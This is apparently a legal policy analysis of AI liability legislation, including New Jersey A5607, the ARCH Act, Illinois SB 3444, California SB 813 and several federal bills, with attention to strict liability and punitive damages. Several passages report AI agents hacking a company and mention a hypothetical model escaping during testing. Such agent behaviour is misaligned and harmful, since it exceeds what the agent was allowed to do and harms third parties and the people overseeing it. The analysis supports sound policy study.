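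HB 712 supplements Maryland's common law, so the *Owens-Illinois v. Zenobia* threshold for punitive damages would still apply. A patient could recover compensation by proving that the developer should have known of a defect, but to recover punitive damages she would have to prove that it actually knew of the defect and deliberately disregarded the danger. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty, but a state limit on noneconomic damages would cap that penalty in cases of death or injury.

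New Jersey's stricter A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for any injury to a user, even if they took all reasonable care. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) notes that the bill does not specify whether the user must prove a defect, which existing New Jersey law requires. Supporters say the bill is based on model legislation by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other groups. An Assembly committee approved A5607 on 19 October 2026 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee.

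Strict liability to users is poorly suited to catastrophic risk because most victims of a catastrophe would never have used the system. If AI agents shut down a hospital, its patients would have no claim under that part of A5607. The 2025 Rhode Island bill instead covered only non-users, which makes more sense for catastrophic risk because users can at least decide whether to accept a danger they know about.

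Classifying AI systems as products could still affect punitive damages. Georgia, for example, caps most punitive awards at $250,000 but exempts product liability cases. Courts have only begun to decide whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, but the parties settled in January 2026. If Georgia's legislature copied New Jersey's definition, it could remove the cap in chatbot cases without mentioning punitive damages, though plaintiffs would still have to meet the state's culpability threshold.

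A5607 also lets users harmed by a breach of its privacy and operating rules recover $5,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Those rules include a requirement that providers check the chatbot monthly for risks of harm to users. If a provider skipped a check and this harmed 200,000 people, it could owe $1 billion, as much as the uninsurable risk in the earlier illustration. A judge might reduce that total on due process grounds, as a federal appeals court suggested in the ViSalus case. The total would also depend on the number of users harmed, not the chance of a catastrophe.

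### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill that any state could adopt. The act would declare developing, training and releasing the most powerful AI models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, serious injuries to at least 500 people, major disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion of property damage.

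If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect all their losses from any one of them, and that developer could seek contributions from the others. A company that only used the model would owe nothing under the act. A developer could not contract out of its liability or defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. If a developer released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes that copies or modified versions caused over the next five years.

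The act has no punitive damages clause. Because it preserves every other claim and remedy in state law, victims of a reckless developer could still seek punitive damages in the usual way. The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. At $10 million per life, 100 deaths would cost the developer $1 billion in compensation, and one $5 million penalty would add half a percent to that amount.

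That penalty could even hurt a plaintiff who sought a large punitive award under some other rule, because of the third due process guidepost. A developer facing a $10 billion punitive award would point out that the legislature had set a maximum penalty of $5 million for a violation that killed 100 people.

The act's main weakness is that developers become strictly liable only after a catastrophe, when they may be unable to pay. In the earlier illustration, a developer that could raise $200 billion would expect to pay only 2 percent of the $1 billion risk. Strict liability would work much better for a disaster that killed 500 people, because the developer could pay the full damages.

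The clinical trial near miss might fall outside the act. The patients' injuries cost $50 million, and if there were fewer than 500 patients and none of them died, the harm would not be catastrophic. The patients could still argue that ordinary strict liability applies to smaller accidents, and a judge might agree, because the act's sentence declaring AI development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law" does not mention catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute does not seem to want this. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the activity as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". To cover near misses, a state would have to remove the minimum number of victims, and it would still need a rule on punitive damages.

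### Why sponsors chose strict liability

The sponsors' main concern is that victims may get no compensation. The Future of Life Institute calls proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when only the developer knows how it designed and trained a model. Gu and Carson were similarly concerned that if an AI system harms someone in a way its user neither intended nor could have foreseen, the victim has no claim against the user and may struggle to prove that the developer was careless. Strict liability removes the need for that proof, but higher punitive damages would not help a victim who could not win the case.

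Strict liability is also easier to defend politically because it extends an existing doctrine. The institute compares AI development with blasting and storing explosives, where companies already pay for the harm they cause even when they are not at fault. What's Up Newp quotes Weil describing the 2025 Rhode Island legislation as "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". Opponents could much more easily dispute that description if the bill let a jury order a careful company to pay $10 billion.

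These political reasons are an inference, since neither the institute's summary nor the Rhode Island sponsors' statements mention punitive damages. But starting with strict liability makes sense even for someone who wants all of Weil's proposal, because the punitive damages he proposes depend on it. The danger is that a legislature will then consider the problem solved and do nothing about uninsurable risks.

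### The Illinois shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, is close to the opposite of the ARCH Act. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model, would be liable for a "critical harm" only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

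A developer could also qualify by accepting certain European Union safety requirements or by agreeing to let a US government agency evaluate its models. The developer would not need new documents for a model if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated.

The ARCH Act and SB 3444 both apply at about 100 victims or $1 billion of damage. Once harm reaches that level, the ARCH Act makes a developer liable even if it was careful, while SB 3444 can free a developer from liability even if it was negligent. For example, if a negligent developer's system acts on its own and kills 99 people, the developer owes $990 million at $10 million per life. If the system kills one more person, the developer owes nothing under SB 3444, provided it has met the bill's conditions.

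SB 3444 would not directly change the threshold for punitive damages. A reckless developer falls outside its liability shield and could still owe punitive damages. But recklessness would now also determine whether victims received any money, so its definition would matter more. If a court required a high probability of harm before finding recklessness, victims of an unlikely disaster would not receive even compensatory damages.

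OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Munis also interviewed two legal scholars who criticised the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that fault usually does not matter when a company's activity is highly dangerous, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer acted intentionally. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a weak requirement. The bill gives developers a reason to publish a safety plan and follow it until release. But negligence law already gives them a reason to follow a good plan,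 and SB 3444 would remove that reason for the largest accidents.

Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and to report incidents that could have killed or seriously injured at least 50 people. Those reports would reveal some near misses. The bill would also make developers liable for certain injuries to children.

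SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full Senate. According to the bill history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), it missed a series of extended deadlines and went back on 22 May 2026 to the Assignments Committee, where it had started.

### California's audit law

An early version of California's SB 813 contained a milder form of protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that it would have let private organisations certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

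The legislature dropped that presumption, and the governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The law sets up a voluntary system in which a state agency recognises qualified auditors, but it gives developers no immunity. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for auditors.

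An audit could help either side in a dispute over punitive damages. A developer that hired a recognised auditor and followed its advice would have good evidence that it did not consciously disregard people's safety. But if the auditor warned of a danger and the developer released the system anyway, the patients could use the warning to show that management knew of the danger. Recognised auditors might also produce better estimates of catastrophic risk, which any charge based on expected harm would need.

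### The federal proposals

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Like Senator Blackburn's draft, it would create federal claims against AI developers. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists these claims as defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products. Leake & Andersson report that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so a state that held careful developers liable for punitive damages could probably keep that rule for claims under its own law.

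The act would apply to lawsuits filed after it passed, even if the injury happened earlier. According to the National Law Review, this raises due process concerns. Those concerns would be more serious for punitive damages than for compensation, because a developer must have fair notice of how severely a government may punish it.

Members of Congress responded with several bills after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act that autumn. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Companies that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent "recklessly" caused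 hacking damage. As in Rhode Island, a court would apparently have to apply a human mental state to software.

Murphy said that company heads who developed AI irresponsibly could face prison, a harsher penalty than punitive damages. But the bill would probably not apply to the careful company in the earlier example of an escape during testing, because the company could say it had used reasonable safeguards. Under Weil's proposal, the company could still owe punitive damages for the risk that remained.

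On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Trahan also helped write the FRONTIER Act, a separate measure that contains safety rules.

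Most of the other proposals would let the government stop dangerous systems instead of making companies pay for the risk. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

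Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

A power to stop dangerous systems is useful in an emergency, and it can prevent a catastrophe that no court could compensate. It is less useful when a disaster is unlikely but would be very costly. A judge would probably not halt the system in the earlier illustration over a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. If the judge allowed the release, the developer would pay nothing for that $1 billion risk unless another law required it to.

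Lau and colleagues suggest that states may act before Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November 2026 elections, and many candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, but these governments may not expand tort liability for AI. Expanding it has bipartisan support in Congress, where Hawley, a Republican, has sponsored both the AI LEAD Act and the bill on hacking by AI agents.
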